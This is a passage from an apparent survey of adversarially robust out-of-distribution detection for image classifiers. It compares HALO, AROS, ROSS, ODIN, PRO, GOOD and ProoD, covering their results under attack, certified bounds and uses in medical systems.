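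ATD depends heavily on the network that supplies the features. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues used a network with ordinary training, the AUROC under attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images fell from 69.3% to 2.9%, even though they still trained the discriminator against attacks.

### HALO's joint objective

HALO, which Lyons Keenan and colleagues published in 2025, goes back to using a single classifier. It starts from TRADES, which splits a classifier's error under attack into its ordinary error and the error on pictures close enough to a decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. An OOD detector also sorts inputs into classes, "in" and "out", so the same split applies to it. HALO minimizes

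$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[L_{\text{class}}(f(x),y) + \beta\max_{\delta}\text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big) + \gamma L_{\text{class}}(f(\tilde x),\tilde y)\Big] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim O}\Big[\text{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,U\big) + \beta\max_{\delta}\text{KL}\big(f(x')\,\|\,f(x'+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal. The terms with $\beta$ penalize any change that an attacker can make to the network's output. ALOE trains only on attacked pictures. HALO has separate terms for accuracy on clean pictures and stability under attack, so an engineer can adjust the balance between them.

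The divergence from $U$ equals $\log K - H(f(x'))$, where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. With ten classes, the divergence is 2.30 when the network is certain of one class and 0 when it gives each class 10%. Minimizing the divergence therefore maximizes the entropy on outliers. By default, HALO uses a generalized form of entropy as its OOD score, so training optimizes almost the same quantity that the detector later uses.

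The term with $\gamma$ is the "helper". Adversarial training often teaches a network to keep the same label for changes much larger than the attack budget, which lowers accuracy. HALO therefore doubles the attacker's change to get $\tilde x = x + 2\delta$, and trains the network to give $\tilde x$ the label $\tilde y$ that an ordinary network gives to $x+\delta$. The helper raised the average clean AUROC from 90.2% to 92.0% and the AUROC under two-sided attack from 58.8% to 60.4%.

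Lyons Keenan and colleagues also say that HALO can be tuned towards one kind of attack or the other by weighting the two $\beta$ terms differently. The best settings gained only about half a percentage point over the default.

### AROS's stabilized features

Mirzaei and Mathis (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, use no outlier images in the standard version of their method, AROS. They first adversarially train a classifier on in-distribution images and remove its last layer. They then fit a Gaussian to the features of each class, sample points from it, and keep only those with very low density. Within one class, low density means a large Mahalanobis distance from the mean, so these fake outliers lie at the outer edge of the class.

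The next part is a *neural ordinary differential equation*. It treats the features as the starting point $z(0)$ of a path that follows $dz/dt = h(z)$ for a fixed time, where $h$ is a trained network. A point where $h(z)=0$ is an equilibrium, and it is stable if paths that start nearby return to it. This happens if every eigenvalue of the Jacobian $J$ of $h$ at that point has a negative real part. Computing eigenvalues at every training step would be awkward, so AROS uses a simpler sufficient condition, that each diagonal entry of $J$ is negative and its absolute value is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row.

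For example, the matrix with rows (−3, 1) and (1, −2) meets this condition, and its eigenvalues are about −3.62 and −1.38. In a linear system with this matrix, a disturbance shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-1.38t}$. AROS uses a length of five time units, after which less than 0.1% of the disturbance remains.

The training loss turns the condition into penalties:

$$L_{\text{class}}\big(B(z(T)),\,t\big) + \gamma_1\|h(z(0))\| + \gamma_2\exp\Big(\sum_i J_{ii}\Big) + \gamma_3\exp\Big(\sum_i\Big(-|J_{ii}| + \sum_{j\ne i}|J_{ij}|\Big)\Big)$$

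The label $t$ marks real features as in-distribution and fake ones as OOD. The $\gamma_1$ term makes the features start close to an equilibrium, and the last two terms encourage the condition on $J$. Mirzaei and Mathis print the $\gamma_2$ term with a minus sign inside the exponential. That would reward positive diagonal entries and make the system unstable, so the version here follows the condition they state. The final layer $B$ has perpendicular weight vectors to keep the two groups of equilibria apart. The score is the probability that $B$ gives to the OOD class.

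AROS trains for stability with penalties, so the trained network may not fully satisfy the stability condition. Stability also covers only small enough disturbances to the features. The method does not prove that a pixel change of 8/255 keeps the disturbance that small, so the evidence that AROS resists attacks comes from its test results.

### Comparing the results

The next table gives AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, CIFAR-100 as OOD data and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lyons Keenan and colleagues used 40 PGD steps. Mirzaei and Mathis used 1,000 steps with ten random starts and attacked in-distribution and OOD images together.

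| Method | Tested by | No attack | Score-raising | Score-lowering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 91.4% | 3.3% | 49.8% | 0.1% |
| ATOM | Mirzaei and Mathis | 94.2% | – | – | 1.6% |
| ALOE | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 73.8% | 50.8% | 53.7% | 31.9% |
| ALOE | Mirzaei and Mathis | 78.8% | – | – | 16.1% |
| ATD | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 80.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% | 35.0% |
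| ATD | Mirzaei and Mathis | 82.0% | – | – | 37.1% |
| HALO | Lyons Keenan and colleagues | 83.4% | 66.9% | 67.5% | 48.9% |
| AROS | Mirzaei and Mathis | 88.2% | – | – | 80.1% |

HALO outperforms the older methods but still does no better than chance under the two-sided attack, while AROS loses only eight points. These papers don't compare the two methods directly, and the networks differ (a ResNet-18 for HALO and a much larger WideResNet for AROS). Network size probably doesn't explain the gap, because AROS on a ResNet-18 still had an AUROC of 74.4% under attack.

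Results on other data vary widely. Each entry below gives the AUROC before and after an attack on both kinds of picture.

| In-distribution and OOD data | Budget | HALO | AROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 94.6% → 61.9% | 93.0% → 86.4% |
| Traffic signs, textures | 8/255 | 99.8% → 94.3% | – |
| CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 68.2% → 24.1% | 74.3% → 67.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 60.9% → 33.4% | – |
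| ImageNet, textures | 4/255 | – | 78.3% → 69.2% |

HALO works well on traffic signs, where the OOD data are plainly different. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested exceeded 50% under the two-sided attack. The number of classes doesn't seem to be the main cause of these low scores, since training HALO on subsets of CIFAR-100 with 25, 50 or 75 classes changed the results only modestly.

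Mirzaei and Mathis tested AROS with one component removed at a time, again with CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Replacing the stability loss with an ordinary classification loss cut the AUROC under attack from 80.1% to 17.6%, while replacing the fake outliers with random noise cut it only to 76.5%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the stability loss.

Surprisingly, a version without adversarial training of the feature network still had an AUROC of 56.7%, while ATD lost almost all its protection after the same kind of substitution. Either the stability loss can make up for fragile features, or it makes the gradient unreliable for the attacker. The second explanation is plausible because a system in which disturbances die out also has very small gradients, which rounding errors can destroy.

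Some evidence counts against it. AutoAttack, a suite that includes an attack that doesn't use gradients, lowered AROS's AUROC only to 78.9%, and an adaptive version lowered it to 76.4%. An attack designed for AROS, such as one that targets the features before the differential equation, would be a better test.

### What happens to feature-statistics scores

ALOE and HALO mainly use output scores, ATOM uses an extra output class, and ATD and AROS train separate detectors on the features, so most of these results do not concern feature statistics. AROS uses class means and covariances to make its fake outliers, but it doesn't compare new pictures with those statistics.

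The table lists the tests that did use a distance score, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and 8/255 attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. AROS adapts its stability loss from SODEF, an earlier classifier.

| Training | Score | OOD data | No attack | Both attacked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 4.3% | Mirzaei and Mathis |
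| Adversarial | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 | 81.4% | 25.6% | Mirzaei and Mathis |
| SODEF | Mahalanobis | CIFAR-100 | 75.4% | 57.7% | Mirzaei and Mathis |
| Helper-based adversarial | Mahalanobis | Eight datasets | 78.9% | 36.9% | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |
| ALOE | Mahalanobis | Eight datasets | 82.7% | 13.2% | Azizmalayeri and colleagues |
| HALO | Relative Mahalanobis | Six datasets | 83.2% | 59.6% | Lyons Keenan and colleagues |

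Adversarial training helps the Mahalanobis score, but not enough. Borji's distance penalty also defeated the score completely on an adversarially trained network. Training a network to produce the desired outputs on outliers doesn't reliably protect its features. Under the score-raising attack in the 2022 re-test, the softmax score on the ALOE network kept an AUROC of 66.4%, while the Mahalanobis score on the same network fell to 36.9%.

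The HALO row looks better than it should because the attack wasn't designed for the score it tested. Lyons Keenan and colleagues attacked the relative Mahalanobis score by making the softmax probabilities more or less even, which suits an entropy score but not a distance. The attack still lowered the AUROC to 69.7% when it changed only in-distribution images, 74.4% when it changed only OOD images, and 59.6% when it changed both. They considered this sufficient proof of vulnerability and didn't run an attack on the distance itself. The score's worst-case AUROC in that test is therefore at most 59.6%, and a tailored attack could well lower it much further.

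The evidence for a nearest-neighbour detector has the same problem. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) adversarially trained a network to produce compact classes and measured the distance from each picture's features to those of a nearby training picture. On CIFAR-100, the average AUROC was 87.3% without an attack and 88.1% under PGD. Since the detector did better under attack, the attack was almost certainly not aimed at it. Li and colleagues used five standard attacks from a software toolbox, each with ten steps, and these were probably aimed at the network's predicted label.

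### The price of protection

Unlike post-hoc detectors, these defences require new training. Training a ResNet-18 with HALO took about 75 minutes on one H100 GPU, and 23 hours for a version that used extra training images. AROS took about 30 hours on CIFAR-10 and 430 hours on ImageNet, on a smaller workstation GPU.

Performance on ordinary pictures also suffers. On the CIFAR-100 test, outlier exposure without adversarial training had a clean AUROC of 90.6%, compared with 83.4% for HALO. HALO's classifier correctly labeled 84.2% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and 60.5% of CIFAR-100 pictures. Adversarial training may therefore make a system that rarely faces attackers less safe overall.

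Methods that train on outliers also depend on which outliers the engineer picks. In HALO's tests, training without outliers lowered the average clean AUROC from 92.0% to 76.3% and the AUROC under two-sided attack from 60.4% to 43.7%. Suitable outliers must not overlap with the training classes but should resemble inputs that nobody has seen yet. AROS uses fake outliers, so engineers don't have to collect pictures, but adding real food photographs still raised its AUROC under attack slightly, from 80.1% to 81.6%.

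The protection also depends on the kind and size of change used in training. Doubling the perturbation budget to 16/255 lowered AROS's AUROC on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 to 70.3%, a gradual decline. Other kinds of change can do more damage, as rotations and shifts did to GOOD in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

### Re-tests by other researchers

Other groups have repeatedly measured lower scores for these defences than the original papers did. ATD's designers reported 69.3% under two-sided attack, but the two later groups found 35.0% and 37.1%. Part of the difference arises because the original average included easy OOD datasets such as handwritten digits. ATD still reached 95.5% on those digits when Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested it. They also left out the extra training images that ATD's feature network had originally used. With those images, ATD reached 44.7% on CIFAR-100, still below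 HALO's 49.4% under the same conditions.

The re-tests also have errors. Mirzaei and Mathis list the same results for CIFAR-10 networks as for CIFAR-100 networks, both for ALOE and for ATD, when the OOD data are LSUN or iSUN, two datasets of scenes. At least some of those entries must be wrong. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 72.6% for ATOM under PGD, compared with 6.7% in the 2022 re-test. This gap is further evidence that Li and colleagues' attacks were too weak to test the defenses reliably.

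No independent re-test of HALO or AROS seems to be available, although one may exist. HALO's designers checked for uninformative gradients. With the top softmax probability as the score, a gradient-free attack left the AUROC on CIFAR-100 at 68.6%, while PGD lowered it to 45.5%, so the gradients were useful to the attacker. For AROS, whose reported robustness is much greater, an independent attack would be more informative than another comparison with older defences.

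## Defences added at test time, and what can be guaranteed

Adversarial training requires a new network, and Fort's ensembles require a second one. Test-time defences avoid both requirements by keeping the trained network and changing only how the detector scores each image, usually by scoring altered copies of it.

### ODIN and PRO

Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) proposed ODIN in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Before scoring a picture, ODIN takes one small step that makes the classifier more confident:

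$$\tilde{x} = x + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x)\big)$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the top softmax probability, computed at a high temperature such as 1,000, and $\eta$ is at most 0.004, or about one brightness level. The step tends to raise confidence more on in-distribution pictures than on OOD ones. With a CIFAR-10 DenseNet and a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution pictures, ODIN cut the share of cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures wrongly accepted from 34.7% to 4.3%.

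Newer tests are less favourable. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list an average AUROC of 86.3% for ODIN on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, compared with 89.8% for the plain top softmax probability. Their own method, PRO, steps in the opposite direction. It takes up to seven small steps that raise the OOD score and keeps the highest score it finds:

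$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S(x_t)\big), \qquad S_{\text{PRO}}(x) = \max_{0 \le t \le K} S(x_t)$$

The idea is that training makes a network's confidence stable around in-distribution pictures but not around others, so the steps should raise the scores of OOD pictures more. Chen, Yeh and colleagues applied PRO to GEN, a score based on how evenly the softmax spreads its probabilities. Average AUROC rose from 90.3% to 91.8% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and from 92.1% to 95.0% on a network chosen for its resistance to corruptions such as blur and noise. On ImageNet the gains were small and inconsistent.

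Both methods were meant to improve detection on unaltered pictures, but Stoica and colleagues argue that each also gives some accidental protection against one direction of attack. A plausible mechanism is that after a score-lowering attack, an OOD picture's score has little room to fall further, while ODIN's step can still lower the scores of unattacked in-distribution pictures and so restore part of the gap. PRO would do the same in reverse after a score-raising attack. PRO's steps also push in the opposite direction to a score-lowering attack, but they are too small to undo much of a 4/255 change.

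### How ROSS computes its score

ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues published in 2026, avoids choosing a direction. It makes 25 copies of the picture, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and computes an existing OOD score $S$ for every copy. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. From the 25 scores $S_i$, ROSS computes the median $M$ and the *median absolute deviation* $D$, a measure of spread that a few extreme values barely affect:

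$$M = \operatorname{median}_i\, S_i, \qquad D = \operatorname{median}_i\, |S_i - M|$$

The threshold $T$ is the value that 95% of held-out in-distribution pictures' medians stay below. With the sign reversed so that high scores mean OOD, the published formula simplifies to

$$S_{\text{ROSS}} = M - \frac{\lambda}{D}\,\max(0,\; T - M)$$

with $\lambda = 0.05$. A picture whose median is above $T$ keeps that median as its score. A picture below $T$ gets a reduction, which is larger when its scores are more stable.

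Suppose there are five copies instead of 25, their scores are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 12, and $T$ is 8. The median is 5, and the distances from it are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 7, so $D = 1$ and the final score is $5 - 0.05 \times 3 = 4.85$. If the scores were instead 4.9, 4.95, 5, 5.05 and 5.1, $D$ would be 0.05 and the final score would be 2.

The reduction applies only to pictures that already score below $T$, so it never moves a picture across $T$. An operator who sets the alarm at $T$, for a false alarm rate of about 5%, therefore gets the same decisions from ROSS as from the median alone. The reduction affects only decisions at lower thresholds and the AUROC.

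Stoica and colleagues justify the reduction by assuming that scores vary more around OOD pictures. Their results support this only on CIFAR-10, where the spread alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 70.5%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the figures were 34.4% and 38.4%, so in-distribution pictures tended to have the less stable scores. Most of the method's benefit seems to come from the median, since adding the reduction to the median of GEN raised the AUROC by one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and changed it by less than 0.1 on the other two datasets. For the energy score on CIFAR-10, the reduction lowered the AUROC from 87.5% to 84.4%.

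### Results in both attack directions

The table gives AUROCs under 40-step PGD attacks at 4/255, averaged over six OOD datasets.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, score-raising | CIFAR-10, score-lowering | CIFAR-100, score-raising | CIFAR-100, score-lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 48.7% | 25.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| GEN | 52.4% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
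| PRO with GEN | 71.9% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| ROSS with GEN | 72.0% | 71.6% | 56.7% | 57.7% |
| fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 28.4% |
| ROSS with fDBD | 74.3% | 74.6% | 57.1% | 58.5% |

Only some of these results fit the claim that ODIN and PRO each protect in only one direction. On CIFAR-100, ODIN helped against attacks that lower scores and hurt against attacks that raise them, while PRO with fDBD did the opposite. (The paper's prose swaps ODIN's two figures, but its table supports the claim.) On CIFAR-10, however, ODIN changed the softmax result by less than two percentage points in either direction, and PRO with GEN gained 19 points against one attack and 17 against the other.

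ROSS did about equally well in both directions. At 8/255, its AUROC with fDBD was about 59% on CIFAR-10 and 43% to 45% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 result is worse than chance but far above the 11% of fDBD alone.

### Did the attacks account for the smoothing?

In these tests the attacker followed the gradient of the underlying score, GEN or fDBD, at the picture itself, not the gradient of the ROSS score. The resulting picture fools the underlying detector, but ROSS scores 25 noisy neighbours of that picture, which the attack did not target. The large improvement shows that the attack doesn't carry over well to the neighbours, but the tests didn't measure how ROSS would fare against an attacker who targets them.

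Stoica and colleagues say that the median and the spread are "inherently resistant" to gradient-based manipulation because computing them requires no gradient. That doesn't follow. A detector that doesn't *use* gradients can still *have* one, and the Mahalanobis score without preprocessing is an example. With 25 copies, the median is simply the score of one copy, say the one with noise $g_m$, so away from ties

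$$\nabla_x M = \nabla_x S(x + g_m)$$

The spread is the difference between two copies' scores, so the attacker can differentiate it too. They don't know which random noise the detector will draw, but they can draw their own and average over it:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x S(x + g_i)$$

This technique is called *expectation over transformation* (EOT). With 25 copies, each step takes about 25 times as much computation as a step against the underlying score. An attacker could also try to shrink $D$, because the reduction grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

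The supplement to the ROSS paper describes one test of this kind, an EOT attack on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 with five noisy copies. The attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving the AUROC about three percentage points higher. Stoica and colleagues take this as evidence that the ordinary attack is close to the best one, and they cite a finding by Gao and colleagues that EOT has no advantage until the noise reaches about 0.5.

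The result could equally mean that the adaptive attack was badly tuned. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack is at least as strong. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as the usual number of EOT samples and says attackers must use enough of them to approximate the average well. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examined published defences, warns that random ones are notoriously hard to evaluate. Stoica and colleagues also report that black-box attacks up to 8/255 could not reliably degrade ROSS, but they give no figures. They maintain that smoothing does not mask the gradient. If so, a stronger gradient attack is feasible, and a test with more samples, more steps and several starting points would settle the question.

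ROSS can be applied to Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour and Gram-matrix scores, but it was not tested with any of them, so its effect on them is unknown.

### The cost on ordinary pictures

Noise also obscures information the detector needs. On unaltered pictures, ROSS with GEN had an average AUROC of 84.7% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on CIFAR-100. Chen, Yeh and colleagues report 90.3% and 80.2% for GEN alone on the same benchmark, about six and ten percentage points higher. On ImageNet, ROSS reached 84.2%, only slightly below the average of 84.6% that their figures imply for GEN alone. But the ROSS paper has no attack results for ImageNet.

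The amount of noise controls the trade-off. These are the AUROCs for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10.

| Noise | No attack | 4/255, score-raising | 4/255, score-lowering | 8/255, score-raising | 8/255, score-lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15% | 65.98% | 55.65% | 44.82% | 18.94% |
| 0.05 | 89.55% | 71.11% | 66.65% | 54.90% | 43.85% |
| 0.1 | 84.72% | 71.95% | 71.62% | 56.85% | 54.32% |
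| 0.25 | 58.84% | 57.41% | 57.21% | 55.80% | 50.46% |

Noise of 0.25 doesn't provide useful robustness. An 8/255 attack lowers the detector's performance by only eight percentage points because it was barely better than chance before the attack. Noise of 0.05 looks like a better choice than 0.1 for a system that rarely faces strong attacks, because it lowers performance by less than one percentage point compared with GEN alone and still helps considerably at 4/255.

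ROSS added little computing time. On a consumer graphics card that processed the copies in parallel, it took 11.4 milliseconds per CIFAR image, compared with 9.6 for the top softmax probability alone. Larger images would probably slow it down more.

### What median smoothing guarantees

An advantage of smoothing over the other defences described so far is that it comes with a theorem. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proved it in *Detection as Regression* for systems that draw boxes around objects in pictures, but it holds for any numerical score.

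Let $G$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ in every pixel value, and let $Q_x(q)$ be the value below which a share $q$ of the noisy scores $S(x+G)$ falls. The median is $Q_x(0.5)$. If an attacker changes the picture by $\delta$, with a Euclidean length of at most $r$, then

$$Q_x\big(\Phi(-r/s)\big) \;\le\; Q_{x+\delta}(0.5) \;\le\; Q_x\big(\Phi(r/s)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

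To see why, fix a score $y$ and consider the region of pictures that score $y$ or less. Suppose a noisy copy of $x$ lands in that region with probability $p$. When the attacker moves the picture by a distance $r$, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and some of it may leave the region. Among all regions with the same starting probability, the one that loses most is cut off by a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Only the noise along the move matters for such a region, and that noise follows a one-dimensional bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If $p = \Phi(a)$ before the move, it is $\Phi(a - r/s)$ afterwards. For any region, therefore,

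$$P\big(S(x+\delta+G) \le y\big) \;\ge\; \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/s\big)$$

Let $y = Q_x(\Phi(r/s))$. Then $p$ is at least $\Phi(r/s)$, so the probability after the move is at least $\Phi(0)$, or one half. At least half the new scores are no higher than $y$, so the new median is at most $y$. The same argument for scores of $y$ or more gives the lower limit.

When $r = s$, the limits are approximately the 16% and 84% quantiles of the original scores. If a detector's threshold is 13.8 and only 10% of an OOD picture's noisy copies score below it, the 16% quantile is at or above the threshold, so no change of length $s$ or less can bring the median below 13.8. More generally, if a share $p$ of the copies scores on the correct side of the threshold, no change shorter than $s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ can move the median to the wrong side.

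Smoothing with the mean gives a weaker result, because a few extreme scores can move the mean a long way. Chiang and colleagues note that its guarantee depends on the function's lowest and highest possible scores, and this range may be enormous for a squared distance.

The difficulty is the size of $r$. Changing each of a CIFAR picture's 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a total change of length

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$$

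With ROSS's noise of 0.1, $r/s$ is about 17. The median is then guaranteed only to stay between two quantiles that each leave out less than $10^{-67}$ of the scores, which is no useful limit. Even if 99.9% of the noisy copies were on the correct side, the safe length would be 0.31, or 1.4 brightness levels on every value. Raising the noise to 1.74 would narrow the limits to the 16th and 84th percentiles but hide the picture.

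The theorem also concerns the true median over all possible noise, which a detector can only estimate. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 noisy copies per picture, while ROSS uses 25. If all 25 are on the correct side, we can be 99.9% confident only that at least 76% of all possible copies would be. The safe length is then about 0.07, a third of a brightness level per value. ROSS's results at 8/255 are therefore purely experimental. The theorem doesn't rule out a successful attack at that size, though an attack may still fail.

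### Certified bounds on confidence

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) sought guarantees instead. One reason was that training on outliers can produce zero gradients, which can make a weak detector look robust to PGD.

Their detector, GOOD, bounds the network's output by *interval bound propagation*. If every pixel value can change by at most $\varepsilon$, each value lies in a known interval. A layer computes weighted sums, so its lowest and highest possible outputs can be calculated from these intervals. For example, if $a$ lies between 0.49 and 0.51 and $b$ between 0.29 and 0.31, then $2a - b$ lies between 0.67 and 0.73. Repeating this through the layers gives bounds on the network's output that hold for every attack that changes each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$.

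The limits are often too wide because the method treats each number as independent. For example, if two units both copy an input between 0 and 1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic puts it anywhere from −1 to 1. This excess width grows with depth, so GOOD needs a fairly shallow network trained to keep the intervals narrow. Training minimizes the largest possible difference between any two logits for inputs near example outliers, which keeps the class probabilities nearly even. For one picture of a chimpanzee, the CIFAR-10 version is guaranteed to keep its confidence in every class below 22.7% when each pixel value changes by at most 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

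Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) removed the restriction on the classifier in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*. Their detector, ProoD, trains a small separate network to estimate $p(\text{in}\,|\,x)$, the probability that a picture is in-distribution, and mixes it with an ordinary classifier's output:

$$p(y\,|\,x) = p(y\,|\,x,\text{in})\;p(\text{in}\,|\,x) + \frac{1}{K}\big(1 - p(\text{in}\,|\,x)\big)$$

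The classifier's own probability can never exceed 1, so

$$\max_{\delta}\, p(y\,|\,x+\delta) \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\,\max_{\delta}\, p(\text{in}\,|\,x+\delta) + \frac{1}{K}$$

Only the small network needs interval bounds. If the upper bound on $p(\text{in}\,|\,x+\delta)$ is below 0.2, a ten-class system's confidence stays below $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 = 28\%$, even if the attacker has completely fooled the classifier.

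The guaranteed AUROC in the next table is a lower bound on the AUROC under any attack on the OOD images within the budget. The 0% for outlier exposure means that the method could not prove a bound above 0%, not that an attack lowers the AUROC to 0%.

| Detector and in-distribution data | OOD data | Budget per value | No attack | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
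| GOOD, all outliers bounded, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |
| GOOD, easiest 80% bounded, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, all outliers bounded, house numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| ProoD, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 76.6% | 17.4% | 17.3% |
| ProoD, nine animal groups from ImageNet | Flowers | 0.01 | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |

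The guaranteed AUROC of 98% on house numbers, at nearly 8/255, is remarkable. However, house numbers look nothing like the objects in CIFAR-10, and the guarantees on harder pairs are close to chance or below it. ProoD's classifiers were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Its guaranteed AUROC is within one percentage point of its AUROC under attack in every row, so the remaining weakness is in the detector itself, and better proof techniques could hardly raise the guarantee.

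These certificates cover only score-lowering attacks. Meinke and colleagues deliberately left out altered in-distribution pictures, partly because protecting them usually lowers accuracy. They also found in 2021 that no method could give a useful guarantee at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution pictures. Performance at that threshold matters more to an operator than the AUROC. Unlike ROSS, both detectors require new training and example outliers.

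### Certificates for feature statistics

GOOD and ProoD bound output confidence, so their guarantees don't cover distances between features. Median smoothing also works for feature statistics, because its proof assumes nothing about how the detector computes $S$. Smoothing a Mahalanobis, nearest-neighbour or Gram-matrix score therefore gives a valid guarantee, but only for the small Euclidean changes calculated above.

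*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2023) makes the same point about Euclidean certificates for any detection method and network. Standard detectors that had no guarantee under a per-pixel budget got guaranteed AUROCs above zero under a Euclidean one. The paper also removes noise before detection with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. A guarantee is still possible because the denoiser can be treated as part of the function being smoothed. The drawback is again the large number of noisy copies.

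*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) gives a related guarantee for classifiers that can output "uncertain". It certifies how far a picture can change before the smoothed classifier confidently predicts a different class, but it does not concern feature distances either. A CIFAR-10 classifier output "uncertain" more often on 200 CIFAR-100 pictures of telephones and keyboards than on pictures of its own classes.

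Interval bounds could in principle extend to the Mahalanobis score. If $\Sigma^{-1} = A^\top A$, the squared distance to class $c$ is

$$d_c(x) = \big\|A\,(\phi(x) - \mu_c)\big\|_2^2$$

Multiplying by $A$ acts as one more linear layer, so interval arithmetic gives a range for each entry of $A(\phi(x)-\mu_c)$. Squaring the value nearest zero in each range and adding the squares gives a lower limit on the distance, and the smallest limit over all classes bounds the score. But $A$ greatly magnifies directions with little variance, so on an ordinary deep network most of the ranges would probably be wide enough to include zero, leaving a limit too close to zero to guarantee anything. A useful certificate would need a network trained for narrow intervals, as GOOD's is. It is unclear whether anyone has built and tested one.

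## Relying on these detectors in deployed systems

How much attacks matter to an operator depends largely on who controls the input. A hospital's images mostly come from its own machines, so the usual danger is an accidental change. González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures*, mention changes in how scanners acquire images and gradual shifts in the patient population, and warn that these can go unnoticed within one institution. Nobody designs these changes to defeat the detector, so its results on unaltered OOD data are the relevant evidence. On a website that accepts uploaded files, a stranger may choose every pixel value, so the attack results apply much more directly. A detector can move from one situation to the other, for example if a hospital starts accepting scans that patients upload.

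### What a high score triggers

One of the clearest published examples is a robot that holds an injection needle during eye surgery. A probe in the needle takes about 700 depth readings per second, and a neural network uses them to estimate the needle's distance from the retina. A wrong estimate could injure the eye, so Jungo, Doorenbos and colleagues added a Mahalanobis detector to the robot in *Unsupervised out-of-distribution detection for safer robotically guided retinal microsurgery* (2023).

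The detector groups the readings into scans of ten and passes each scan through an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. For each of the classifier's nine blocks of layers, it stores a mean and a covariance computed from 334 good scans. It adds up a new scan's distances from the nine means, and if the sum exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the scan and does not use it to estimate a distance.

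Jungo and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from pig eyes. When they corrupted up to 90% of the test scans, the average distance error on the accepted scans hardly changed. That test was generous because the detector rejected exactly the share of scans they had corrupted, and nobody would know that share during surgery. The detector also did best on a mix of 258 naturally corrupted scans and 258 good ones, where it clearly beat a classifier trained on artificial corruptions. This was a feasibility study and did not include deliberate attacks.

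At ten readings per scan, the system gets about 70 scans per second. With a 5% false alarm rate, it would reject three or four good scans every second, so the robot would need a rule for how long it can safely continue without a new estimate.

In other medical proposals, a person decides what to do. González and colleagues' detector runs alongside a network that outlines lung damage in CT scans. It measures how far the network's features are from a single Gaussian fitted to the training data, then averages these distances over the whole scan. A high score means the outline can't be trusted for that patient. *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023) suggests adding a warning that the model has probably failed, to counter people's tendency to trust automated results. In *AT-CXR* (2025), a system for sorting chest X-rays, a Mahalanobis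 score based on hand-designed image measurements instead of network features helps determine where each case goes next.

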